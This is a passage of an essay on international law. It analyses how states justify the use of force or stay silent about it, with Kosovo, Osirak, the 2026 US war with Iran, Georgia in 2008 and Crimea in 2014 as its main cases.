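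The law did not change after Kosovo. In 2005 the General Assembly's World Summit agreed that states could use force through the Security Council to protect populations from atrocities, but it endorsed no right to act without the Council. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos conclude that Kosovo is now good evidence against a right of humanitarian intervention, because so many states rejected the idea when NATO acted.

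It is harder to say how much of this the disclaimers achieved. Even if all nineteen members had argued as Britain did, opposition from Russia, China, India and most developing countries would probably have been enough to keep the law as it was. The disclaimers would have mattered more if other governments had been undecided or silent.

Calling the Kosovo action unique also carried a risk, which the British lawyer Vaughan Lowe pointed out soon after the war. He warned that if NATO said its action was unique and set no precedent, other states would treat it as a precedent for using force whenever they said their own case was unique. They might do so even where NATO's members saw no moral justification. Lavrov made this kind of argument in 2014 when he said that Crimea was as special as Kosovo. He did not need to show that NATO had claimed a legal right, or that Crimea matched any of Matheson's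 factors.

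## States that give no legal basis for using force

NATO's members explained the Kosovo bombing at length, and other governments later used those explanations for their own purposes. A government can try to avoid this through strategic silence, which means deliberately not stating a legal basis for its own use of force. The term does not cover silence by onlooking states, which may count as acquiescence.

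Some governments deny an operation or refuse to comment on it, so nobody can be sure who carried it out. Others admit the operation and explain why they did it, but make no legal claim. A government may also make a legal claim that is too vague to compare with the facts, or that comes long after other states have had to respond. A vague claim can give other governments almost as little to accept or reject as silence does.

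### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, but it gave no legal basis for bombing a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007.

Israel claimed self-defence after destroying the Iraqi reactor Osirak. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487. Brian Finucane, a lawyer who has helped to draft letters to the Council on the use of force, describes the American reasoning in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a Just Security article about the 2026 war with Iran. American officials saw no evidence that Iraq had attacked Israel or was planning to, and they said that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify striking it in self-defence.

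Israel did not acknowledge its 2007 strike on the al-Kibar site in Syria until 2018. Syria did not press the matter, and the Security Council adopted no resolution like Resolution 487.

Syria had its own reason to keep quiet, because a debate in the Security Council would have raised the question of what the building was for. Israel's silence probably made that choice easier, since Syria's leaders did not have to answer a public boast. But two cases are too few to separate the effect of Israel's silence from that of Syria's embarrassment.

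The strikes also left different legal records. In 1981 Israel gave other states a specific argument, and they rejected it. Forty-five years later, Finucane can still quote the American response against the United States. Israel offered no legal argument for the Al-Kibar strike, so other states had none to answer. Lawyers who favour a right to destroy weapons programmes early can point out that the Security Council did not condemn that strike, and their opponents can reply that Israel claimed no such right at the time. By staying silent, Israel avoided a second condemnation but gave up any chance of winning acceptance for its view of self-defence.

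### The Syrian airfield and Stuxnet

When the United States struck a Syrian airfield in April 2017, it gave Syria's use of chemical weapons as its reason but made no legal claim. A year later the United States, Britain and France struck Syria after another suspected chemical attack, and the British government published its legal position. It claimed that a state may exceptionally use force to relieve overwhelming humanitarian suffering if there is no practicable alternative and the force is necessary and proportionate. This was close to what George Robertson had told Parliament about Kosovo in 1999.

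Any government that quotes the British position to justify its own intervention has to explain why nothing short of force would have saved lives, and critics can hold it to that test. A government that cites the American strike of 2017 has no such test to meet, but it also has no American legal claim to rely on. It can say that the United States did something similar, but not that the United States thought it lawful.

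Silence can also leave it unclear whether an act counts as force at all. Many lawyers argue that the Stuxnet cyber attack on Iran was a use of force. But no state, not even Iran, had publicly said so when Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen discussed it in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a post based on their chapter in a 2024 book. Schmitt and Watts, in *The Decline of International Humanitarian Law Opinio Juris*, call states' reluctance to commit themselves on legal questions "opinio juris aversion" and apply the term to cyber warfare.

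Lawyers then have to work out what counts as force with little help from governments. Corn and Jensen conclude that corrupting the data China uses to develop AI would probably not amount to force, though it might be unlawful interference in China's affairs. They note that there is little state practice on coercive cyber operations.

### Why governments keep quiet

Scholars usually explain covert action by leaders' desire to control escalation or avoid trouble at home. Poznansky (2020), in *In the Shadow of International Law*, adds a legal explanation. The UN Charter and other treaties forbid states to intervene in each other's affairs. Poznansky argues that leaders who want to overthrow a foreign government will do it openly if they can find a legal exemption from this rule, and are more likely to act covertly if they cannot. He argues that they want to protect their credibility and avoid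 open hypocrisy, which is especially damaging for a country like the United States that presents itself as a restrained and legitimate leader.

His main evidence is four American operations in Latin America, where the United States was least constrained and should have worried least about appearances. Responsible Statecraft's *Our covert regime change wars* (2021), a review of the book, summarises them. The United States acted covertly against Cuba in 1961 and Chile from 1970 to 1973, when it had no legal excuse. President Kennedy scaled down the Cuban invasion to make it harder to trace to the United States, though this made it more likely to fail. In the Dominican Republic and Grenada, the United States sent troops openly because it could claim to be rescuing American citizens and, once there, supporting regional organisations.

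The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the theory badly. The reviewer says that the United States invaded openly without a legal justification, and reports that Poznansky accepts that the case may show the limits of his argument. But Finucane points out that the United States did claim a legal basis, arguing that Iraq had materially breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution. Whether Iraq counts against Poznansky therefore depends on how plausible an exemption has to be before leaders will rely on it, and the theory explains much less if almost any argument will do.

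In the cases that do fit, the law changed how the United States acted but did not stop it from acting. The leaders Poznansky describes worried about looking like hypocrites, not about being copied. Looking like hypocrites would hurt them even if no other state ever followed their example.

Secrecy can also help prevent a wider war. The CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered* describes the scholar Austin Carson's argument that secrecy limits escalation by reducing pressure from hawks on either side, which gives leaders more room to bargain. In the earlier example of the imaginary states, if Averna destroys Borland's chemical plant and says nothing, Borland's government can call the explosion an accident. If Averna's president announces the raid on television, Borland's government has to respond or look weak. Secrecy only helps while the victim prefers not to respond. Borland knows its plant is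 gone, and it can still retaliate if it wants revenge, even if Averna says nothing.

### What silence does to the law

In *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, an article that Anderson (2015) introduced on the Lawfare website, the State Department lawyer Alexandra Perina examines how covert force affects international law. She defines covert conduct as conduct that a state does not publicly acknowledge, and she focuses largely on operations that come to light anyway. She does not assume that covert operations are illegal, because states have diplomatic and strategic reasons to hide lawful operations too.

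Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)* quotes a scenario in which someone with ties to a terrorist group dies in a targeted strike in East Africa. Some reports suggest the United States was responsible, and US officials decline to comment. Other reports suggest it was local rivals working for another government. Nobody ever offers a justification. Other states cannot tell whether they should object, or whether the same undisclosed legal theory might one day support a strike on their own territory. The state responsible also worries that others may cite the strike as a precedent for something worse.

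Perina suggests that a state that is going to break the law may do less damage by breaking it covertly, because the act then has no value as a precedent. The reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment supports her, since a state that offers no legal justification makes no legal claim for other states to accept.

If the operation was lawful, however, a government that keeps it secret loses the chance to reinforce or develop the rule it relied on, and leaves that work to third parties. Something similar happened after the 2017 strike on Syria, which the United States acknowledged without making a legal claim. Commentators such as Harold Koh were left to argue over what the strike meant for the law, although the United States had the best claim to say.

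Perina also thinks that unacknowledged force weakens the law. If everyone suspects a state of killing people abroad and the state never explains itself, others may start to doubt that the rules bind anyone. She warns that the rules could eventually lapse as a result.

*Hypocrisy Implies a Moral Code* (Duroy and Trenta, 2026), written after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, argues that abandoning legal justification may do more harm than stretching the law. A state that offers a bad legal argument still accepts that the law applies, and others can rebut its argument, which they can't do if it offers none. Duroy and Trenta find earlier American examples of this silence. In 2020 the Trump administration kept changing its legal rationale for killing the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and then dropped it. In 2022 President Biden announced the killing of the al-Qaeda leader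 Ayman al-Zawahiri by saying that "justice has been delivered", without giving a basis in international law.

They expect other states, especially authoritarian ones, to stop justifying their uses of force too. This is plausible, but they support it with an argument about political consequences rather than cases of governments that did so. Their claim about the law itself is stronger, because under the Nicaragua judgment even a failed plea of self-defence confirms the ban on force, and a government that stays silent gives no such confirmation.

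Silence protects a state better against some kinds of precedent than others. A state that claims no legal right makes a legal precedent much less likely. It has less protection against rhetorical precedent, because a rival can cite any strike that becomes public and describe the strike however it likes. NATO listed the circumstances that made Kosovo unusual, but a government that explains nothing sets no conditions that it can later say a rival has failed to meet. Silence gives no protection against imitation unless the operation stays secret. A government deciding whether to bomb a reactor can see that the al-Kibar strike succeeded and had few consequences for Israel, and it may also learn to say nothing afterwards.

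### The American letter on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign Washington named Operation Epic Fury. L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran* reports that the American ambassador, Michael Waltz, took responsibility for the operation in front of the Security Council. Iran's ambassador replied that the attacks met none of the criteria for self-defence.

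Ten days into the war, the United States did give a legal basis. The *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), signed by Waltz and circulated by the United Nations the next day, invokes the United States' own right of self-defence under Article 51 and the collective self-defence of Israel. It calls the campaign the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" that the United States had reported to the Council in June 2025, after bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

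Waltz does not identify the armed attack that the campaign was a response to. He mentions the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the bombings of a Marine barracks and the Khobar Towers, roadside bombs in Iraq, Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October, and more than a hundred attacks on Americans in Syria and Iraq between 2021 and 2024. He also cites Iran's growing missile production since June 2025 and its nuclear programme. He writes that any judgment of how imminent the threat was must take account of decades of Iranian conduct.

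Finucane found this unconvincing. He argues that the letter specifies no Iranian attack on Israel that would justify helping Israel, and does not explain how attacks by Hamas or other armed groups count in law as attacks by Iran. Any right of self-defence the United States had over the hostage crisis expired long ago, and the United States did not rely on it even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988. The administration also had not shown that an attack was imminent. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center wrote in his resignation letter of 17 March that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

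On Iran, the United States invoked Article 51 in writing and claimed that its actions were necessary and proportionate. Davit Khachatryan's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, published by the Center for International Policy, therefore goes too far in accusing the administration of an "explicit abandonment of any pretense of legal compliance". But other governments had little way to assess the claim of self-defence. They needed to know who attacked whom, and when, and Waltz cited forty-seven years of incidents without singling out the attack that justified the response.

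Two days after Waltz signed the letter, the Security Council condemned Iran's retaliatory strikes on Gulf states and Jordan. As Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) points out, the resolution does not mention the American and Israeli bombing. This contrasts sharply with Resolution 487, but the United States could have vetoed any criticism of its own war, so the omission is poor evidence that the Council's members accepted the American claim.

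### The memorandum of April 2026

The US State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave a much fuller account on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The department posted it on its website. It usually also sends statements to the media and publishes them on official social media, but it did neither this time, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026). The account came days before a 1 May deadline for the administration to obtain approval for the war (Lewis and Zengerle, *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades*, 2026), so Rubinstein may have been writing for Congress as much as for other governments.

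Rubinstein argues that no new war began in February. In his view, Iran had attacked the United States and Israel for years, directly and through armed groups, so an armed conflict existed by June 2025 at the latest. Such a conflict ends only when the fighting has stopped with some stability and permanence. After June 2025 there was a ceasefire for negotiations, but all sides kept planning for more fighting. The February attack therefore resumed an existing conflict, and a state in an existing conflict does not have to show again that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary and proportionate. He adds that the campaign would pass the tests of necessity and proportionality anyway.

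In the March letter, Waltz had discussed the imminence of the Iranian threat, but Rubinstein states that the United States does not rely on imminence. Rubinstein also writes that Israel had asked for American help. Waltz had not mentioned a request, although the Nicaragua judgment requires one for collective self-defence.

In a footnote, Rubinstein argues that a state need not wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to stop that government may come before it has the weapon. The United States rejected a similar position over Osirak. Another government could quote Rubinstein's argument, even though his own case does not depend on it.

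In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, Finucane welcomes the decision to publish a legal argument but rejects the argument. President Trump had declared an "Official END" to the war in June 2025, and that October the State Department listed the conflict between Iran and Israel among those he had ended. Rubinstein also gives different dates for when the conflict began, each qualified by "at least" or a similar phrase. The dates matter because they help settle who attacked first. For example, Iran's missile barrages against Israel in April and October 2024 followed an Israeli strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus and the killings of a Hamas official in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon.

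Finucane mainly objects that Rubinstein confuses the law on how states must fight once an armed conflict exists with the law on whether a state may use force at all. The capture of a single soldier is enough for the first to apply. Finucane writes that an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine had existed since 2014, but that nobody would say this made the invasion of February 2022 lawful.

Rubinstein has a possible answer in a 2016 speech he relies on, in which Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, said that a state need not reassess imminence before every action once it has "lawfully resorted to force in self-defense". Russia had not acted lawfully in 2014, so the rule would not help it. But Egan was talking about armed groups, and only about imminence. Finucane quotes an American government document from the same year which states that necessity and proportionality continue to limit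 self-defence during an armed conflict. Because the first resort to force must be lawful, the argument also depends on the original armed attack, which neither Waltz nor Rubinstein clearly identified.

Outside the legal debate, Eric Alter argues in Asia Times that the administration's changing rationales mean that allies cannot rely on American principles and adversaries cannot predict when the United States will use force. He advises it to choose one justification, such as Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz. But Rubinstein presents the closure as part of Iran's reaction to the campaign, and a government cannot justify starting a war by citing what its enemy did in response.

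The memorandum came too late to inform the first reactions to the war, but other states can now respond to its specific claim or copy it. Any government with a long-standing enemy and a shaky ceasefire could describe its next attack as the resumption of an old conflict. Iran could do the same by calling the strikes of June 2025 the original armed attack.

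## Georgia 2008: Russia's claims to protect nationals and stop genocide

When Russia went to war with Georgia in August 2008, Russian officials said that they were defending their peacekeepers, protecting Russian citizens, stopping a genocide and exercising a "responsibility to protect". Western governments had used much of this language before, some of it about Kosovo. Yet Russia insisted, both before and after the war, that recognising Kosovo's independence was illegal.

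The Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini led an EU-commissioned inquiry into the war. Its findings are in IIFFMCG's *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia* (2009). The mission started work months after the fighting and had no access to intelligence reports. Outside experts wrote the chapters of its second volume, but the mission treats the first volume as authoritative.

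### The five-day war

South Ossetia and Abkhazia are regions of Georgia that broke away in wars in the early 1990s. Under a 1992 agreement, Russian, Georgian and Ossetian battalions jointly kept the peace in South Ossetia, with a Russian officer in command. A 2002 Russian law let former Soviet citizens become Russian citizens without the usual five years' residence or knowledge of Russian. Most people in the two regions came to hold Russian passports.

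On the night of 7 to 8 August 2008, after weeks of skirmishes, Georgian artillery shelled Tskhinvali, South Ossetia's main town. Russian forces drove the Georgians back and advanced well beyond South Ossetia and Abkhazia, taking up positions in towns such as Gori and the port of Poti. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, negotiated a ceasefire on 12 August. About 850 people had died, and well over 100,000 civilians had fled their homes. On 26 August Russia recognised both regions as independent states.

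A Georgian commander initially said the operation was meant to restore constitutional order in South Ossetia. The government disowned his statement and said the operation was countering a Russian invasion. IIFFMCG could not substantiate Georgia's claim of a large-scale Russian incursion before 8 August, though it thought some Russian troops other than the peacekeepers were already in South Ossetia, along with volunteers or mercenaries.

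The mission concluded that Georgia's attack was unlawful. Georgia had accepted in agreements of 1992 and 1996 that the ban on force applied to this conflict. Even if Georgia was defending its villages against South Ossetian attacks, the mission did not accept that shelling a town for much of the night with heavy artillery and multiple rocket launchers was necessary or proportionate. Russia was therefore responding to an unlawful attack, which gave it a stronger initial case for using force than it would have in Ukraine in 2022. According to EurasiaNet's *EU report pins blame on both Georgia and Russia for 2008 war* (2009), both governments expressed "selective satisfaction" with the findings.

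### Defending the peacekeepers

Russia's main legal argument was self-defence. In a letter to the Security Council on 11 August, its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, invoked Article 51 and said that Russia's only aim was to protect its peacekeepers and citizens and prevent future attacks on them. The United States had made a similar argument in the Oil Platforms case, claiming self-defence against Iran over an alleged attack on an American warship in the Persian Gulf. Both countries treated an attack on their forces abroad as an attack on the state.

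IIFFMCG's legal experts accepted that this could apply to peacekeepers. The Russian battalion was in Georgia lawfully, and Russia kept ultimate military command of it. The facts were less certain. Russia told the Security Council on 10 August that twelve peacekeepers had died on the first day, but later told the mission that the first attacks had killed two and wounded five. Georgia said its troops had fired back after being shot at from the peacekeepers' compounds. The mission had no independent reports to settle the matter, although it thought Russian casualties likely.

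The mission therefore concluded that if Georgian forces attacked the peacekeepers, Russia could lawfully defend them with proportionate force. But it found that sending tanks deep into Georgia, deploying warships in the Black Sea and bombing the upper Kodori Valley, a Georgian-held area next to Abkhaz territory, were not "even remotely commensurate with the threat to Russian peacekeepers". Once Russia went beyond defence, Georgia was acting in lawful self-defence, even though its own attack days earlier had been unlawful.

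Russia justified sending more troops to Abkhazia separately. It conceded that Georgia had never attacked Abkhazia but said there were "compelling reasons to believe" Georgia would do so after dealing with South Ossetia. Russia was claiming self-defence against a future attack, as other states have also done. The experts replied that the Georgian army was already in retreat by 9 August, when the Abkhaz operation began, so an attack on Abkhazia was neither imminent nor feasible.

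Russia also called its campaign a "peace enforcement operation", although the 1992 agreement did not allow it to send heavily armed reinforcements or take sides. Britain's representative told the Security Council that citing peacekeeping duties as the reason for Russia's action was a "gross distortion".

### Protecting Russian citizens

On 8 August President Dmitry Medvedev said that the constitution obliged him "to protect the lives and dignity of Russian citizens wherever they may be". The following January his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly that protecting Russian citizens in South Ossetia was a ground for self-defence.

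The United States had used the safety of its citizens to justify invading the Caribbean island of Grenada in 1983. *The Russian Reversal* (Combe, 2024), by an American military lawyer, describes how a coup there led Washington to fear for nearly a thousand Americans, including some 600 students. Critics called the rescue a pretext. At least one other country planned to evacuate its citizens peacefully, and US troops stayed after the rescued Americans had left. President Reagan's orders also included restoring democratic government and keeping Cuba out.

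Lavrov's argument went further than the American one for Grenada by invoking the state's own right of self-defence. The State Department's legal adviser had expressly not relied on that right, even though the American military's Joint Staff had recommended notifying the UN of a self-defence claim under Article 51.

Both interveners also had invitations, the United States from Grenada's governor general and an organisation of neighbouring Caribbean states, and Russia from South Ossetia's authorities, who formally asked for help at 11 a.m. on 8 August. But Grenada was a recognised state, and on that date not even Russia recognised South Ossetia as one. IIFFMCG's experts concluded that South Ossetia could defend itself against the Georgian attack but could not lawfully invite a foreign army to help. They thought letting secessionists call in other states would escalate civil wars and give intervening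 states an easy pretext.

The mission found no customary right to use force to protect nationals abroad. Governments have sometimes tolerated short rescues, such as Israel's raid on Entebbe in 1976 or Germany's evacuation of 120 people from the Albanian capital by helicopter in 1997. The mission said that even if such operations are lawful, they must be limited to rescuing and evacuating people, and Russia's campaign went much further. It listed the American interventions in Grenada and Panama among those that mostly drew disapproval. Russia's campaign resembled these interventions more than it resembled the tolerated rescues, so even a successful comparison with them would have given Russia little legal support.

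Russia's claim also depended on whether the people it said it was protecting were Russian nationals. A state may decide who its citizens are, but other states need not accept the decision if the person has no adequate connection with that state, such as family ties, long residence or government service. IIFFMCG held that former Soviet citizenship was not enough, because it had become Georgian citizenship at independence. Georgia did not allow dual nationality or consent to the mass naturalisation of its citizens. The mission concluded that the vast majority of people with new Russian passports were still Georgians under international law.

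The experts considered it "abusive" for Russia to rely on these people's need for protection, because Russia's own policy of handing out passports had created the reason for intervening. This seems right. Grenada was different because, whatever the danger to the American students there, the United States had not given passports to Grenadians before invading.

### The accusation of genocide

On 10 August Medvedev said that Georgia's actions "cannot be called anything other than genocide". Vladimir Putin, by then prime minister, spoke the same day of "elements of genocide". Russian officials initially said that Georgian forces had killed about 2,000 civilians in South Ossetia, but in December 2008 Russian investigators put civilian deaths at 162.

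Before the 2008 war, parliaments in Russia and in North and South Ossetia had already accused Georgia of genocide against Ossetians in 1920 and between 1989 and 1992. According to experts for the international fact-finding mission on the conflict (IIFFMCG), supporters of Kosovo's independence had argued that most people there wanted it and that the parent state had committed genocide against them. The experts say Moscow and its allies in Georgia's two breakaway regions looked for ways to apply both arguments to Georgia.

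The lower death toll made the accusation less plausible but did not disprove it. The 1948 Genocide Convention distinguishes genocide from other crimes by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. The Russian investigators maintained that Georgian military plans, ruined Ossetian homes and the use of indiscriminate weapons against civilians showed this intent.

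The experts were not persuaded that Georgia had intended genocide. Ordinary fighting could have destroyed the homes, and the use of indiscriminate weapons was evidence against an intention to destroy one group, because such weapons are hard to aim at a particular group. The experts also cited the International Court of Justice's 1999 order in Yugoslavia's case against Belgium over the NATO bombing, which held that a bombardment does not by itself prove genocidal intent. The mission concluded that neither the law nor the factual evidence supported the allegation of genocide.

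When the mission asked about the accusation, Russia said its statements should be seen in the context of "preliminary information" from the first hours of the conflict. That might excuse what Medvedev and Putin said in August, but Russian investigators were still alleging genocide when they met the mission in Moscow in July 2009.

The exaggerated figures may also have contributed to further violence. South Ossetian forces and armed groups looted and burned Georgian villages, and the mission found that several elements pointed to ethnic cleansing of Georgians. Human Rights Watch interviewed residents who justified the burning by citing Russian television reports of "thousands of civilian casualties".

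### The responsibility to protect

In a BBC interview on 9 August, Lavrov said, "According to our Constitution there is also a responsibility to protect." "Responsibility to protect" is the name of the principle behind the 2005 World Summit's agreement on protecting populations from atrocities, and the principle applies to threatened people of any nationality. Lavrov applied the name to a duty in Russian law to protect Russian citizens.

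Russia never formally claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, but Medvedev spoke of dying civilians and called Russia the historical guarantor of security for the peoples of the Caucasus. IIFFMCG's experts thought such statements raised the issue implicitly. They rejected the argument because international law recognised no such right without Security Council authorisation. They added that Russia, as a neighbour with strategic interests in the region, would have been poorly suited to exercise such a right.

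The mission also said that Russia could not use the argument because it had persistently rejected it when NATO intervened in Kosovo. If that is correct, a state that denies an exception to the ban on force loses the right to rely on it. The mission did not need this point, since it had already found that no exception existed. The point also limited only Russia's legal claims, so Lavrov could still use the phrase to embarrass Western governments.

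### Opposing Kosovo's independence while using its arguments

Lavrov said in 2008 that splitting Kosovo from Serbia would mean the "subversion of all the foundations of international law", according to Opinio Juris' *Kosovo, South Ossetia, and Crimea*. In April that year, President Putin ordered closer cooperation with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. He distinguished this from other countries' "politicised and unlawful decisions to recognise the unilaterally proclaimed independence of Kosovo", which he also called "precedent-setting".

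Putin could say both things because a rhetorical precedent does not have to be lawful. A government can borrow an argument simply because its critics used it first, and still condemn what they did. Medvedev and Lavrov did not need to name an American case. In the statements on protecting citizens that the mission quotes, they relied on the Russian constitution and Article 51 and mentioned neither Grenada nor Panama.

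Combe believes that past American uses of force gave Russia some political cover, but asks whether Russia was following the American example or whether similar incentives had led both countries to similar arguments. In Georgia, there is better evidence that precedent influenced Russia's dealings with Abkhazia and South Ossetia than that it influenced the decision to fight. After Kosovo declared independence, Russia promised to reassess its relations with the two regions, and in March 2008 it lifted restrictions on Abkhazia. Russia used the Kosovo precedent selectively. Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova, also appealed for recognition that month, but IIFFMCG's experts found that Russia applied the precedent to Georgia, a choice they linked closely to Georgia's hopes of joining NATO.

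Recognising the two regions was harder to reconcile with Russia's earlier statements and actions. Putin had announced that Russia would not repeat the West's mistake of formally legalising a secession. For more than a decade Russia had supported Security Council resolutions affirming Georgia's territorial integrity, and it had crushed a separatist movement at home in Chechnya.

At a press conference in January 2009, Lavrov answered the charge that Russia was being inconsistent. He still described the recognition of Kosovo as contrary to international law, but said that Russia had stopped an act of aggression in Georgia "fully in line with our international obligations". He accused Russia's critics of inconsistency in turn, asking why people who constantly talked about the responsibility to protect had forgotten it when Georgia began killing innocent people. He added that Russia had been protecting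 citizens "directly on the borders of Russia, not in the Falkland Islands", a jab at Britain, which had fought Argentina over the distant islands in 1982.

This answer partly defends Russia's first response, since IIFFMCG agreed that Georgia had attacked unlawfully, but it does not explain why Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent. The mission found that international law gives no general right to secede outside colonial rule and apartheid, and that states had not generally accepted an exception even for genocide. It counted Russia's own position on Kosovo as evidence against such a right. Russia also recognised Abkhazia on the same day as South Ossetia, although by Russia's own account Georgia had never attacked Abkhazia.

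## Crimea and Ukraine: how Russia used Kosovo and Iraq

In Georgia, Russia could at least point to a Georgian attack that the EU's investigators later judged unlawful. Ukraine had not attacked anyone when Russia took Crimea in 2014, and Russian leaders relied much more openly on what Western governments had done in Kosovo.

### Independent for a day

In February 2014 protesters in Kyiv drove out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, an ally of Moscow. Days later, armed men without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea, an autonomous region of Ukraine with a mostly Russian population and a Russian naval base at Sevastopol. With the gunmen still inside, members of the parliament installed a new regional government and called a referendum.

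On 11 March the Crimean parliament and Sevastopol's city council adopted a declaration of independence, to take effect if voters chose to join Russia. Its opening, included in a press summary by UNMIK, the UN mission in Kosovo, cites the International Court of Justice's Kosovo opinion of 22 July 2010 as confirming that part of a country can declare independence unilaterally without breaking international norms.

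The referendum followed on 16 March. Voters could choose to join Russia or to restore Crimea's 1992 constitution, which had given the region much wider autonomy, but they could not choose to keep the status quo. Russia officially reported that more than 82 percent voted and that over 96 percent of those chose to join Russia. Russia recognised Crimea as a state on 17 March and signed a treaty annexing it on 18 March.

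A Russian law of 2001 let part of a foreign country join Russia only by treaty with that country, and Ukraine would never have signed one. Treating Crimea as an independent state, even for a single day, allowed Russia to sign the treaty with Crimea instead.

### What Putin took from Kosovo

In *Address by President of the Russian Federation*, Putin defended the annexation of Crimea before both houses of parliament on the day he signed the treaty. He brought up Kosovo twice, for different purposes.

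Vladimir Putin used Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence to argue that Crimea had been free to leave Ukraine. He said Western governments had agreed that Kosovo could separate from Serbia without the central government's permission, and that the International Court of Justice had agreed with them. He quoted two sentences from the Court's advisory opinion saying that international law does not prohibit declarations of independence. He also quoted the United States, which had told the Court in a written statement in April 2009 that such declarations often break domestic law without breaking international law. In his view, Crimea had done exactly what these texts allowed, and the people who wrote them were now outraged.

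Barlovac reported for the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the United States called the referendum illegal that week and said, as it had since 2008, that Kosovo was a unique case that did not justify other breakaways. Putin asked what made Kosovo unique. If it was the number of people killed, he said, the Court had not mentioned that, and the logic would require every conflict to produce deaths before anyone could secede.

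Later in the speech, Putin listed NATO's 1999 bombing of Belgrade among Western wars that also included Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. He used it to discredit his accusers, who he said preferred "the rule of the gun" to international law. He did not claim that the bombing gave Russia any right to act, and he denied that Russia had intervened in Crimea. He said Russian forces were already there under a basing agreement and had stayed below its limit of 25,000.

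The denial lasted a month, until Putin acknowledged on television on 17 April that Russian servicemen had stood behind Crimea's "self-defence" units. Meanwhile, Russia had been offering justifications for using force. Its ambassador told the Security Council on 3 March that Yanukovych had asked for Russian troops, and officials spoke of threats to Russian speakers. In *Crimea*, the international lawyer Anne Peters reads the claim about Russian speakers as an appeal to humanitarian intervention or the responsibility to protect. On that reading, Russia was borrowing after all from the arguments for the 1999 Kosovo war, particularly Britain's.

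### Russia's earlier view of secession

In 2008 and early 2009, Lavrov called Kosovo's secession unlawful and defended Russia's conduct in Georgia as a response to aggression. Putin had no aggression to point to in Crimea, so he adopted the argument that had been made for that secession.

Five years earlier Russia had argued the opposite before the Court. In its written statement of 16 April 2009, Russia said that peoples could exercise self-determination inside an existing state, as Russia's own peoples did through republics and autonomous regions, and that other countries should apply the same principle (Russian Federation, 2009). Crimea was already an autonomous republic within Ukraine. Russia also told the Court that the law might allow secession only in truly extreme circumstances, such as an armed attack by the parent state that threatened a people's existence.

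Russia also insisted that the Court should judge Kosovo's claim by conditions in February 2008, not by the violence of the 1990s. It argued that by 2008 most displaced Albanians had gone home, and Serbia had a new government and was not threatening anyone in Kosovo with force. Russia added that Belgrade could hardly be blamed for rejecting a plan that took away part of its territory.

Russia read the Court's July 2010 opinion narrowly. In a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *After UN Court Ruling Fears of Global Separatism*, the foreign ministry stressed that the judges had assessed only the declaration and had expressly not addressed whether Kosovo had a right to secede. The ministry also said the opinion provided no legal basis for Kosovo's independence, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slams Kosovo Ruling*. This reading was accurate, and it rules out Putin's use of the same opinion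 in 2014.

Putin was holding Western governments to a rule that he attributed to them and that Russia itself rejected. He was not announcing a change in Russia's position on secession, since Russia did not go on to recognise Kosovo. Peters concludes that Russia showed no *opinio juris* in favour of a right to secede from an oppressive state, because it consistently denied that right to groups at home, such as the Chechens. She considers its use of law purely strategic.

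### How far Crimea resembled Kosovo

Värk (2014), in *The Advisory Opinion on Kosovo's Declaration*, calls Kosovo and Crimea "only superficially comparable". In both cases, a regional assembly declared independence against the will of the central government and powerful foreign states approved, but the resemblance weakens as more details are compared.

**Violence beforehand.** Kosovo's Albanians had suffered the killings and expulsions of 1998, whereas Putin himself boasted that nobody had died in Crimea. Russia alleged widespread abuse of ethnic Russians in Ukraine, but Peters dismisses this as invention, citing a UN human rights office report of 15 April 2014. She considers Russia's false factual claims more important than its bad legal arguments, because even a generous right to secede would not have applied to people who were not oppressed.

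Putin's objection to using the death toll to distinguish Kosovo from Crimea is fair against anyone who treats casualties as the test. But lawyers who defend Kosovo's secession rely on persecution and exclusion from political life. A state can inflict both without a war, and Ukraine had inflicted neither on Crimea.

**International administration.** The UN had run Kosovo since 1999 with Yugoslavia's consent. Peters argues that this consent and the arrangements that followed created a "legal firewall" between the bombing and the declaration of independence, so the bombing, even if unlawful, was too remote to taint the secession. Crimea had no comparable arrangements. Russia sent the troops, helped to set up the vote and took the territory, all within three weeks.

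The UN began to prepare talks on Kosovo's final status in 2005. The former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari led them and recommended supervised independence in March 2007. The Security Council could not agree on his plan, and a further round of talks run by Russia, the European Union and the United States also failed. Russia complained that these talks had encouraged the Kosovo Albanians to expect independence and so gave them little reason to compromise. The complaint has some merit, but Russia took part in the process throughout, whereas the new Crimean authorities held no talks on independence with Kyiv.

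Kosovo, like Crimea, had many foreign troops on its territory. In 2009 Russia told the Court that international forces and police in Kosovo clearly outnumbered local ones, and that this raised the question of whether Kosovo qualified as a state. Crimea in March 2014 would have failed the same test by a wider margin. The more important difference is that the Security Council had authorised the troops in Kosovo, while neither the Council nor Ukraine's government had approved anything Russian troops did outside their bases.

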